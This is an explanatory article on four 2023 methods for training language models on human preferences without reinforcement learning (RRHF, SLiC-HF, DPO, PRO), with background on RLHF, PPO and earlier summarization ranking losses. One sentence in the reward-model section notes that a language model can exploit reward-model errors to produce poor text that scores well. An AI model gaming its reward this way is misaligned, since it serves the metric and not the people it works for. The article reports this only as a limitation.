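# RRHF, SLiC-HF, DPO and PRO: four ways to train language models on preferences without reinforcement learning, April to June 2023

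## How language models were trained on human preferences in early 2023

RRHF, SLiC-HF, DPO and PRO are four methods for training a large language model on human preferences, meaning records of which answers to the same prompt people liked better. Research teams at Alibaba, Google, Stanford and Peking University published them between April and June 2023. The abbreviations stand for Rank Responses to align Human Feedback, Sequence Likelihood Calibration with Human Feedback, Direct Preference Optimization and Preference Ranking Optimization.

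The standard technique at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a separate network, the reward model, to human comparisons of responses, then trained the language model by trial and error to write responses that scored well on it. Each of the four teams replaced the trial and error with a loss function (a number that training reduces) computed from the language model's own probabilities. They may not have done so independently, since three of the four losses are close to ones that researchers on text summarization had published in 2022. The losses are easier to understand after RLHF, which starts from the probability a language model gives to a piece of text.

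### How a model scores a response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each position it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its $n$ tokens, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

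$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This sum is the sequence log-likelihood. It is at most zero, and a value closer to zero means a more probable response. The symbol $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks actions. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI paper on RLHF for text, already treated the language model as a policy.

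Suppose someone asks a model whether the library opens on Sundays, and each word of the response is one token. Response A is "No, it doesn't", and the model gives each of its three words a probability of 0.5. Response B is "No, it closes for the weekend", and the model gives each of its six words a probability of 0.6. A has probability 0.5³ = 0.125 and log-likelihood −2.08, while B has probability 0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047 and log-likelihood −3.06. The model is more than twice as likely to write A, even though each word of B has a higher probability than any word of A.

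Dividing each sum by the number of tokens reverses the order, giving −0.69 for A and −0.51 for B. This length-normalized log-likelihood doesn't penalize a response just for being long, but it no longer tracks how likely the model is to write that response. Normalization also affects training. If an update raises every token's log-probability by 0.1, A's sum rises by 0.3 and B's by 0.6, but both averages rise by 0.1. With a loss based on sums, the same change per token therefore changes a longer response's score more. RRHF and PRO compare averages, while SLiC-HF and DPO use sums.

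### Demonstrations, comparisons and the reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gave RLHF the three-step form that became standard. The paper introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3.

The procedure starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts, and then trained GPT-3 further to reproduce those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The loss is the negative sequence log-likelihood of the written answer. SFT alone is limited because it never shows the model an answer to avoid.

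Researchers asked people to compare responses instead of grading them. Ziegler and colleagues had found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent numerical grades, and that comparisons worked almost as well as grades on synthetic tasks. Ouyang and colleagues showed labelers between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts and asked for a ranking, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. They then took an SFT model, replaced its output layer with one that produces a single number $r(x,y)$, and trained this reward model to agree with the labelers.

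The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. It sets the chance that a response $y_w$ beats a response $y_l$ to the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two means 88%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the labelers' actual choices:

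$$\mathcal{L}_{RM} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

For a single pair, the loss is 0.69 when the two responses score the same, 0.31 when the preferred response scores one point higher, and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. The loss shrinks as the preferred response's lead grows but never reaches zero. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had labelers pick the best of four responses and used the same formula with four terms in the denominator, so the two-response version is a special case of that earlier approach.

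The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score for a prompt does not change its result. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set a zero point themselves, and they shifted the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

A reward model fitted this way predicts human preferences only roughly. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. When the team held out one group of labelers at a time, reward models trained on the other groups predicted the held-out group's choices with 69.6% accuracy. That is close to the limit set by disagreement among labelers, but reward models still make enough errors that a language model can find poor text that scores well.

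### PPO and the KL penalty

In the last step, the language model writes answers to prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT, without human labels), the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Training also needs to limit how far the model drifts from the original. When Ziegler and colleagues used a sentiment classifier as the reward, allowing more drift raised the reward but made the text less natural.

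The restraint is a penalty on drift. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The objective is then

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \Big[ r(x,y) - \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the model in training. The difference between the two log-likelihoods is the log-ratio, the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. Averaged over the model's own responses, it is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the new distribution and the old one, hence the name KL penalty. Take response B from the library example. If the reference model gives it a log-likelihood of −3.06 and training has raised that to −1.06, the log-ratio is 2. With $\beta = 0.05$, the setting in most PPO runs in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*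 (2024), the penalty takes 0.1 off the reward.

Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the term. It keeps the policy's output varied, and in their style experiments it also kept the text coherent and on topic, which the labelers had not been asked to judge. The reason that matters most for the later methods is that it keeps the policy where the reward model's scores are meaningful. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) gives the same reason, that outputs should not stray far from the samples used to train the reward model.

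This objective is hard to optimize directly because the expectation is over $y \sim \pi_\theta$, responses sampled from the model itself. Sampling a token is a discrete step, so gradients cannot be backpropagated through it from the reward to the parameters. Reinforcement learning algorithms instead estimate the gradient from samples. The usual choice for language models was proximal policy optimization (PPO).

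One PPO step comes to six tasks in the breakdown that *HetRL* (2025) uses for its cost model. The policy generates responses. The reward model scores them, the reference model supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty, and a value model (also called the critic) predicts from each partial response how much reward is still to come. Then the policy and the value model each get an update. The value model is there to supply a baseline. A reward of 2 is good news if the critic expected 1 and bad news if it expected 3, and PPO makes a token more or less probable according to this surprise, the advantage $\hat{A}_t$. For each token it maximizes

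$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, set $\epsilon$ to 0.2 for the PPO runs they used as a baseline. At that setting, once a good token has become 20% more probable, there is nothing to gain from pushing it further until new samples arrive. The clipping keeps each batch of noisy estimates from moving the policy too far.

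Training on human preferences was worth considerable effort, because labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

### What PPO cost

The most concrete complaint about PPO was how much memory it used. A standard run keeps four networks in memory at once: the policy, the value model, the reward model and the reference model. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) counts 18 bytes per parameter for a network in training, which needs room for gradients and optimizer statistics as well as weights, and 2 bytes for a frozen one. With two networks in training and two frozen, PPO needs 40 bytes per parameter if all four are the same size. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that is about 280 gigabytes, compared with 126 for SFT. Yuan and colleagues used graphics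 processors with 80 gigabytes each, so PPO at this size would need at least four of them, before counting any working memory. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) note in *SLiC-HF* that, on a fixed budget, the extra networks reduce the size of the largest model one can train.

There were ways to reduce the memory and computation required. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly because training a reward model at full size was unstable. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) loaded a single base model and represented the other three networks as small add-on sets of weights. But these methods took engineering work, and *Efficient RLHF* (2023), which aimed to reduce PPO's memory use, left out experiments with full fine-tuning because of their "extreme cost".

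Sampling was slow because a model has to generate a new response token by token, whereas it can process a finished one in a single parallel pass. PPO needs new responses throughout training, and Ziegler and colleagues used two million per run. Yuan and colleagues give a rough comparison with their own method. Generating responses in advance took four to six hours, and training then took another four to six hours on eight processors, while a version that sampled during training took about 30 hours.

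Reinforcement learning also required choosing the KL coefficient, the clipping range, the sampling temperature, the scale of the reward and the starting point of the value model, and some of these settings interact. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end up at quite different distances from the reference model, so for some experiments they added a controller that adjusted $\beta$ during training. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* used a fixed $\beta$ but lowered it from 0.05 to 0.0325 for larger reward models. Ouyang and colleagues mixed in some of the original pretraining objective to stop their model from getting worse at standard language tasks, which added another coefficient to set.

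Zhao and colleagues wrote that PPO takes "niche expertise", so they did not attempt their own PPO baseline and instead compared their summaries with ones that an OpenAI team had already released. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) called RLHF complex and often unstable, and *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023) described it similarly.

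These statements deserve some skepticism because they come from people proposing replacements for PPO, who had reason to emphasize its faults. Its memory requirements, however, can be calculated independently. *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, which used PPO, also reported instability and traced it to swings in the reward model's scores. In the *Unpacking DPO and PPO* experiments, though, PPO was quite robust to differences in the range of those scores. PPO needed a lot of memory regardless of who used it, but its stability seems to have depended on the implementation.

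### What "reward-model-free" means

People often describe the four methods as reward-model-free. The term fits a loss that developers can use to train on preference labels without a separate reward model, even if some experiments used one. People also tend to use it for three possible savings without distinguishing them.

One option is to drop reinforcement learning, as all four methods do. The loss then applies to texts that already exist, so its gradient can be computed in the ordinary way, and the value model, advantages and clipping become unnecessary.

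A method that drops the separate reward model still needs some way to decide which response is better. Human labels are enough for DPO and one variant of SLiC-HF, whose losses use them directly. The other SLiC-HF variant generates new responses and needs a trained model to rank them. In their main RRHF experiments, Yuan and colleagues scored responses with a publicly available reward model, though the loss would accept human rankings. Song and colleagues could also train PRO on human rankings alone, but in their main runs they used a reward model to rank added responses and set how strongly the loss separated each pair.

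A team can also avoid sampling during training by using offline data, meaning responses and comparisons collected beforehand, possibly from other models. RRHF and one variant of SLiC-HF still sample from a model, but they do it before training starts, so generation doesn't slow the training loop. A known weakness of offline data is that as the policy changes, the recorded responses look less and less like what it would now write. Ziegler and colleagues found a similar problem within RLHF. In 71% of cases, labelers preferred summaries of Reddit posts from a policy whose reward model kept receiving fresh human comparisons over those from a policy whose reward model had only the initial data. The fresh data made no difference on the simpler style tasks.

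The methods differ in how many networks they keep in memory during training. DPO has no reward model but still uses a frozen reference model alongside the model being trained, whereas RRHF can train with a single network once the responses have been scored.

The table gives the date each paper first appeared as a preprint. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, later accepted Yuan and colleagues' paper as a poster and *Direct Preference Optimization* as a talk. Song and colleagues later published their paper at AAAI, a general artificial intelligence conference.

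| Method and paper | First posted, 2023 | Institutions | Later venue | Drops reinforcement learning | Drops the separate reward model | Drops sampling during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF, Yuan and colleagues | 11 April | Alibaba DAMO Academy, Tsinghua University | NeurIPS 2023 | Yes | Possible, but the main experiments used one | Yes by default; responses sampled beforehand |
| SLiC-HF, Zhao and colleagues | 17 May | Google DeepMind, Google Research | None known | Yes | Yes in the "direct" variant, no in "sample-rank" | Yes; "sample-rank" samples beforehand |
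| DPO, Rafailov and colleagues | 29 May | Stanford University | NeurIPS 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PRO, Song and colleagues | 30 June | Peking University, Alibaba Group | AAAI 2024 | Yes | Possible, but the main experiments used one | Yes by default; optional extra |

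## 2022: ranking losses for text summarization, BRIO and SLiC

In 2022, two groups working mainly on text summarization published losses that train a model to give better texts higher probabilities than worse ones. Researchers at Yale and Carnegie Mellon posted BRIO in March, and a Google team posted SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) on 30 September. Both groups were trying to fix a weakness in ordinary supervised training, and neither used human preferences.

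### One reference per article

Summarization models learned by maximum likelihood, the same loss as SFT, from data that paired each article with one reference summary. Suppose the reference for a local news story is "The council will close the pool on Sundays from May". A model might instead write "From May, the pool will be shut on Sundays", which is just as good, or "The council will close the pool on Mondays from May", which is wrong. The probabilities at each position add up to one, so when training makes "Sundays" more probable, "Mondays" becomes less probable. Training also makes "The" more probable as the first word, which makes "From" less probable. The loss therefore discourages a harmless rewording and a factual error in the same way, without comparing the two.

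Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *BRIO* that a model that reduced this loss to zero would give every summary except the reference a probability of zero. Real models never reach zero loss, and their summaries usually differ from the reference. Which summary a model produces depends on how it ranks the alternatives, and this loss doesn't train it to rank them. Exposure bias makes this worse. During training, the model predicts each word from the preceding words of the reference, but in use it predicts from the words it has already written, including any mistakes.

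Liu and colleagues measured how badly this affected BART, a widely used summarization model from Facebook. They generated several BART summaries for each article in CNN/DailyMail, a news dataset, and kept the best and the worst as measured by ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with the reference. BART gave the better summary the higher probability only 54.80% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. After BRIO training, the figure was 79.63%.

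The summaries being compared differed widely in quality. On ROUGE-1, the version of ROUGE that counts single words, the best averaged 53.99 and the worst 33.48. Always choosing the one that BART rated more probable gave an average of 44.88, about one point more than choosing at random. Using BRIO's ratings instead gave 50.10.

### From an ordering to a loss

BRIO training starts from a model that can already summarize. For each training article, the model writes 16 candidate summaries, which are ranked by ROUGE from $y_1$, the most similar to the reference, to $y_{16}$, the least. The model generates the candidates with a variant of beam search. Beam search builds several texts in parallel and keeps only the most probable at each step, and the variant adds a penalty that makes the texts differ.

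Each candidate then gets a score based on the model's own probabilities:

$$f(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|^{\alpha}}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens. With $\alpha = 1$, the score is the length-normalized log-likelihood. Liu and colleagues kept the $\alpha$ that each model already used in beam search, which was 2 for CNN/DailyMail and 0.6 for XSum, a dataset of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Setting $\alpha = 2$ favors long summaries more than $\alpha = 1$ does.

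The scores should follow the ranking, so $f(y_i)$ should be higher than $f(y_j)$ whenever $i < j$. A simple way to penalize violations is to take the amount by which the worse candidate leads, $f(y_j) - f(y_i)$, and count it as zero when it is negative. That would let training stop at a tie, though, so BRIO also requires the better candidate to lead by a margin. The margin is larger for candidates further apart in the ranking:

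$$\mathcal{L}_{ctr} = \sum_{i} \sum_{j > i} \max\big(0,\; f(y_j) - f(y_i) + (j - i)\lambda\big)$$

Liu and colleagues call this a contrastive loss. It is a hinge loss summed over every pair of candidates, which means 120 pairs for 16 candidates. The scores of neighbors in the ranking have to differ by at least $\lambda$, and those of the first and last candidates by at least $15\lambda$.

Suppose three candidates, listed from best to worst, have scores of −0.60, −0.50 and −0.75, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The second candidate leads the first by 0.10 when it should trail by 0.10, so that pair adds 0.20 to the loss. The first leads the third by 0.15, which is the right order but short of the required 0.20, so that pair adds 0.05. The second leads the third by 0.25, more than the required 0.10, so that pair adds nothing. For each pair that adds to the loss, the gradient raises the better candidate's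 score and lowers the worse one's at the same rate, however large the violation. Once all three margins hold, the loss is zero and training on this example stops. In contrast, the Bradley-Terry loss used for reward models keeps decreasing as the lead grows.

The full BRIO objective adds the ordinary maximum-likelihood loss on the reference summary, also called cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{xent} + \gamma\, \mathcal{L}_{ctr}$$

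### Why the ranking loss needs a second term

The contrastive loss depends only on differences between scores, so all 16 candidates can become improbable as long as the bad ones fall furthest. The lost probability goes to texts outside the candidate set, which may be gibberish. The score is also a sum over all the words in a text, so training can lower a bad candidate's score by making one of its words almost impossible at that point. A model that writes one word at a time needs sensible probabilities at every step, and ranking finished texts correctly doesn't guarantee them.

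Facebook researchers had already seen this kind of collapse in machine translation. In *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017), Edunov, Ott and colleagues added the human reference translation to the set of candidates. The model learned to give low probability to nearly everything while keeping the reference slightly more probable than the other candidates, which ruined the translations it generated.

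Liu and colleagues likewise found that a model trained on the contrastive loss alone could no longer write summaries, though it could still rank them well. When they used it to choose among summaries written by an ordinary BART, the chosen summaries scored 47.28 on ROUGE-1 for CNN/DailyMail, compared with 44.29 for BART's usual output. Adding the cross-entropy term produced a single model that could both write and rank summaries, and it scored 47.78 without a separate selection step.

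That result used $\gamma = 100$. A weight of 0.1 gave 45.08 and 1,000 gave 46.83, so the contrastive loss produced most of the gain but still needed some cross-entropy. On CNN/DailyMail, the weight of 100 favored the contrastive loss less than its size suggests, because dividing by the squared length made the scores tiny and $\lambda$ was only 0.001.

Other tests suggest that the model's probabilities had become more informative. A wider beam lets a model consider more candidates, but a model that ranks them badly may choose a worse one. When Liu and colleagues widened the beam from 4 to 100, BART's ROUGE-1 fell from 44.29 to 42.79, while BRIO's rose from 47.78 to 48.23. BART had also learned the phrase "click here" from web links in the training summaries and wrote it in 96 of its test summaries, while BRIO never wrote it. Still, the correlation between probability and ROUGE across a model's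 own candidates rose only from 0.05 to 0.18, so the ranking remained rough.

Liu and colleagues used ROUGE both to train BRIO and to test it, so the gain could have come from exploiting the metric's quirks. To check, they trained another version on rankings from BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare meanings. That version scored 47.53 on ROUGE-1, nearly as much as the one trained on ROUGE. The gain therefore didn't come from exploiting the quirks of one metric, although both metrics measure similarity to the same reference.

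### SLiC's four calibration losses

*Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the SLiC preprint, starts from the same problem and cites BRIO's account of it. Yao Zhao, the first author, later led the work on SLiC-HF. SLiC aims to give higher likelihoods to texts closer to the reference. This is a looser goal than calibration in classification, which usually means that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

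SLiC is a third stage of training, after pretraining and fine-tuning. Before this stage begins, the fine-tuned model generates candidates once for all of its training examples, 15 per example in most of the experiments. Training then minimizes a calibration loss that orders the candidates, plus a regularization loss that limits the damage to the model.

Zhao and colleagues ranked candidates by their similarity to the reference summary, using the vectors that the model itself computes for each token. They avoided ROUGE for ranking because they planned to report ROUGE as their result. For every span of 1, 2, 4 or 8 tokens in a candidate, they found the most similar span in the reference. They then matched spans in the reference to the candidate in the same way and combined the two results. This method requires no extra network, and the vectors also depend on the article, which ROUGE does not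 use.

They tried four calibration losses. In the table, $\ell$ is a candidate's log-likelihood, $p$ its probability and $s$ its similarity to the reference. Plus and minus signs mark the better and worse candidates in a randomly chosen pair, and $\beta$ sets the margin. The last column shows the average relative improvement in ROUGE over the fine-tuned model on four summarization datasets.

| Calibration loss | Formula | Gain |
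|---|---|---|
| Rank | $\max(0,\; \beta - \ell_{+} + \ell_{-})$ | 4.27% |
| Margin | $\max(0,\; \beta(s_{+} - s_{-}) - \ell_{+} + \ell_{-})$ | 3.63% |
| List-wise rank | $\sum_{i<j} \max(0,\; \beta(j-i) - \ell_i + \ell_j)$ | 3.49% |
| Expected reward | $-\sum_i s_i \, p_i / \sum_j p_j$ | 3.47% |

The rank loss sets the same target lead for every pair, while the margin loss sets a larger one when the two candidates differ more in similarity. Zhao and colleagues credited the list-wise loss to BRIO, although their formula uses plain log-likelihoods and BRIO's divides them by a power of the length. The expected reward loss, which they credited to Edunov and colleagues, treats the candidates as the only possible outputs and raises their probability-weighted average similarity.

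They compared these four losses to find out whether the size of a difference in similarity matters, and whether comparing a whole list works better than comparing pairs. The simplest loss, which compares pairs and ignores the size of the difference, did best. It also needs less memory, since each step involves two candidates instead of all 15. But the best and worst losses are only 0.8 percentage points apart, while all four improved results by at least 3.4%, so having the model compare candidates at all mattered more than the choice of formula.

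Zhao and colleagues tested two regularizers: cross-entropy on the reference text, as in BRIO, and KL divergence from the fine-tuned model. The KL term resembles the penalty in RLHF, but SLiC computes it at each token of the reference text, while RLHF computes it on responses the model has just generated. Both regularizers worked about equally well, and the final recipe used the rank loss with the KL term.

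Dropping regularization altogether still left about 85% of the gain. This is surprising because BRIO's ranking loss, used alone, destroyed the model's ability to write. The size of the margins may explain the difference. For a 60-token summary on CNN/DailyMail, BRIO's settings require the best of 16 candidates to lead the worst by 54 in log-likelihood. SLiC's final setting, $\beta = 10$, requires the better candidate in any pair to lead by 10. That makes the better candidate about 22,000 times more probable, but it may be a small enough change for the model to remain usable.

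The calibrated models also needed fewer corrections when generating text. Removing length normalization from beam search lowered the average ROUGE of the fine-tuned models by about 5% but made almost no difference to the calibrated models, probably because the loss had trained them to rank texts correctly by plain sums of log probabilities. On summaries of Reddit posts, the fine-tuned model's ROUGE-1 fell from 27.8 to 24.1 as the beam grew from 1 to 20, while the calibrated model's stayed at about 30.

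SLiC raised a 2-billion-parameter model's ROUGE-1 score on CNN/DailyMail from 44.31 to 47.97. BRIO had scored 47.78 with about 400 million parameters, while SLiC scored 46.63 with 500 million. BRIO did better for its size on this dataset, though it had the advantage of training on the metric used in the comparison. SLiC improved results at every model size tested, from 50 million to 2 billion parameters, and on other tasks, such as writing questions about a passage.

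### Earlier ranking and margin losses

Most parts of BRIO and SLiC were older than 2022. Machine translation researchers had been training systems on pairs of outputs for over a decade. Systems then scored a candidate translation as a weighted sum of features. To find good weights, Hopkins and May (2011), in *Tuning as Ranking*, took pairs of candidates for the same sentence and used BLEU, the translation counterpart of ROUGE, to decide which was better. For the French "il ne va pas", for example, "he does not go" should outscore "she not go". They subtracted one candidate's features from the other's and trained an off-the-shelf classifier to tell from the difference which candidate was better. The classifier's weights became the system's weights. They called the method pairwise ranking optimization, or PRO, the same abbreviation that Song and colleagues chose in 2023 for a different method.

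Hopkins and May adjusted at most a few thousand weights on top of a finished system. With neural networks, researchers could apply a ranking loss to the whole model. Wiseman and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning as Beam-Search Optimization*, ran beam search during training and added a loss whenever the reference, or the part of it generated so far, didn't outscore the lowest-ranked text in the beam by a margin. This exposed the model to its own mistakes, which ordinary training doesn't do. But the loss compared the reference only with wrong outputs, so it didn't teach the model how to rank two imperfect translations.

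Edunov and colleagues came closer to BRIO. In one of their losses, the candidate with the highest BLEU had to outscore each of the others by a margin that depended on the difference in BLEU. They divided scores by length and found that adding a word-level loss improved the results. Liu and colleagues cited them for combining the two kinds of loss. BRIO's main change was to compare every pair of candidates, so the order of the second-best and the worst also matters. It isn't clear how much a more elaborate loss helps. Edunov and colleagues tested five sequence-level losses on German-English translation, and all scored between 32.55 and 32.84 BLEU, compared with 32.23 for the better of two word-level losses. The results for SLiC's four losses were later almost as close together.

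Edunov and colleagues also measured the effect of generating candidates in advance, as BRIO and SLiC do. Training ran 26 times faster than when the model produced new candidates at every step, but the score fell from 32.85 to 32.44. They attributed the drop to stale candidates, since a model may learn to distinguish the candidates in a fixed set after a single update and then learn nothing more from them.

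Another line of work lowered the probability of bad text without comparing it to anything. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, were trying to stop language models from repeating themselves. When their baseline model always chose the most probable next word, 43% of its phrases were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They added a penalty for each unwanted token $c$:

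$$\mathcal{L}_{UL} = -\log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

The penalty is 2.3 when the model gives the token a probability of 0.9, and 0.1 when it gives a probability of 0.1. In one version, the unwanted tokens were words that had already appeared in the text. In another, the model wrote a continuation and the penalty applied to any phrase it repeated. Welleck and colleagues showed that a model can learn from text it should avoid. Their loss penalizes that text regardless of how the model scores the alternatives, while a ranking loss falls to zero once a better text scores higher by a set margin.

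### Similarity in place of preference

BRIO and SLiC both score summaries by their similarity to the reference, which can favor an incorrect summary over a correct one. In the swimming pool example, the summary with the wrong day shares nine of its ten words with the reference and gets a ROUGE-1 of 90, while the correct rewording gets 74. Training with BRIO on this pair would make the error more probable. SLiC's similarity measure may handle rewording better because it compares vectors instead of exact words, but it still measures similarity to the reference.

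The references can be poor. *BRIDO* (Lee, Goka and Ko, 2025) checked summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles with QAFactEval, a metric that uses question answering to test whether the article supports a summary. Ordinary BART scored 80.6, BRIO 65.9 and the references only 48.6. The references are bullet points that news editors wrote to accompany an article, and they often contain facts missing from it. BRIO had learned to write more like the references, including this fault. Lee and colleagues were proposing a replacement for BRIO, and on a second metric, in which a language model grades consistency, BRIO matched BART or scored slightly higher. But the QAFactEval gap is large, and one would expect it from training on similarity to unreliable references.

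Both groups could have asked people which summaries they preferred instead of measuring similarity to a reference. Their losses would not have had to change, because they only need a ranking. Liu and colleagues wrote that the quality measure could take many forms and offered BRIO as an alternative to reinforcement learning for optimizing any chosen metric. Zhao and colleagues knew that OpenAI researchers had produced better summaries by optimizing a reward model trained on human judgments than by optimizing ROUGE, but they still presented SLiC's use of a similarity measure that did not depend on human feedback as an advantage. In April and May 2023, RRHF and SLiC-HF kept the ranking losses and replaced similarity to a reference with estimates of human preference.

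## April 2023: RRHF ranks responses from many sources

Yuan and colleagues built RRHF on a ranking loss, which can use responses from any source, whereas PPO learns only from responses that the model in training has just written. They first collect several responses to each prompt, which may come from the model itself, other models such as ChatGPT, or people. A reward model, ChatGPT or a human labeler then scores the responses. Finally, the language model trains on a loss that pushes the probabilities it assigns to the responses into the same order as their scores. This last step adds about 30 lines to ordinary SFT code.

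### The loss and its debt to BRIO

RRHF scores each response $y_i$ by its length-normalized log-likelihood, $p_i$. If $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, the ranking loss adds up every case in which a response with a lower reward has a higher score:

$$\mathcal{L}_{rank} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j)$$

The second term is the SFT loss on the response with the highest reward, $y_{best}$, and the two terms have equal weight:

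$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{rank} - \log \pi_\theta(y_{best} \mid x)$$

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. ChatGPT's response has a reward of 0.8, a person's has 0.1, and the model's own has −0.9. The model in training gives them scores of −1.4, −1.1 and −0.7, the reverse of the reward order. The three pairs add 0.3, 0.7 and 0.4, for a ranking loss of 1.4. Training lowers the score of the model's own response and raises that of ChatGPT's. If the scores reached −1.00, −1.01 and −1.02, the ranking loss would be zero, because RRHF doesn't require a margin between scores. The SFT term would still make ChatGPT's response more probable.

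Yuan and colleagues credit BRIO as the inspiration for the ranking loss. They kept its hinge loss over every pair of responses, its length normalization (with the exponent fixed at 1) and the idea of adding a cross-entropy term. They dropped the margins because RRHF gave good results without them and tuning their size took time. They also dropped the heavy weight on the ranking term after weights of 10 and 100 did worse in preliminary runs.

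Dropping the weight was a smaller change than it looks, because BRIO divided the log-likelihood by the squared length on CNN/DailyMail, which offset most of the weight. For a 60-token text, each violated pair in BRIO pushes on the log-likelihood with a strength of 100/3,600, or 0.028. RRHF divides by the length only once, so its weight of 1 gives 1/60, or 0.017. At this length, a weight of 100 would have been about 60 times stronger in RRHF than in BRIO.

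The SFT term differs more from BRIO's. BRIO always applied cross-entropy to the human-written reference, while RRHF applies it to the response with the highest reward, even if the model wrote it. RRHF can therefore train on prompts for which nobody has written a good answer.

RRHF also discards information by using only the order of the rewards. Yuan and colleagues chose comparisons over absolute rewards because they considered comparisons easier to learn. But two responses with rewards of −1.00 and −1.01 then count as much as two with rewards of −1 and −3, even though a reward model is much more likely to have the first pair in the wrong order. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) points out that RRHF's penalty for a misordered pair ignores the difference in quality between the two responses, and proposes a version with logistic weights.

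### Comparison with PPO

The main experiments used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, in which each dialogue has two possible replies, one of which a person preferred. Yuan and colleagues started from three models with 7 billion parameters. LLaMA was Meta's language model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Alpaca was a version of LLaMA that a Stanford team had fine-tuned on instructions, and Alpaca-sft was Alpaca with further SFT on the preferred replies in the Anthropic data.

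Each prompt had six responses, which makes 15 pairs. Two responses came from the dataset, and the starting model wrote the other four, usually with the diverse beam search that BRIO had also used. A public reward model trained on the same dataset scored all six. Because the responses to a prompt go through the model together, each processor handled only one prompt at a time. Yuan and colleagues list this as a limitation, since RRHF needs more memory per prompt than PPO even though it keeps fewer networks loaded.

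The table shows the average reward on test prompts, with perplexity in brackets. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model, here GPT-2, predicts a text. It is the exponential of the negative length-normalized log-likelihood, so a perplexity of 20 means an average log-likelihood of −3.0 per token. Fluent text usually has low perplexity, but dull or repetitive text can have it too.

| Starting model | Before training | After PPO | After RRHF |
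|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | −1.89 (20.78) | −1.62 (42.53) | −1.34 (67.12) |
| Alpaca | −1.18 (14.34) | −1.03 (13.84) | −1.02 (14.75) |
| Alpaca-sft | −1.46 (18.98) | −1.25 (19.10) | −1.19 (18.10) |

The replies people preferred in the dataset averaged −1.24, and the ones they rejected averaged −1.48. Compared with that gap of 0.24, the 0.15 that Alpaca gained from PPO is substantial, and RRHF's further 0.01 is negligible. With ordinary beam search instead of diverse beam search, RRHF scored −1.03, the same as PPO.

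RRHF's lead is larger for LLaMA, but the PPO baseline there may be weak. Yuan and colleagues ran PPO with settings that the open-source library trlX provided for a different 6-billion-parameter model. They argue that PPO is sensitive to such settings, so it might have done better with settings tuned for LLaMA.

The RRHF paper also tested whether the ranking loss was necessary. Training Alpaca only to imitate the best of the six responses, as the contemporary method RAFT does with its best samples, raised its score by 0.04, from −1.18 to −1.14. Adding the ranking loss raised it another 0.11, to −1.03. These are single runs, but they suggest that the model learned more from the poorer responses than from copying the best one.

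Like BRIO, a model trained with RRHF can both write texts and judge them. Yuan and colleagues measured how often each model gave the human-preferred reply a higher length-normalized log-likelihood than the rejected one. RRHF raised Alpaca's accuracy from 45.13% to 61.75%, while PPO left it at 46.03%, worse than guessing. The reward model that supplied the rankings reached 68.49%. The PPO and RRHF models had almost the same average reward, but only the RRHF model's probabilities roughly indicated which reply people preferred.

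### What the human judges could show

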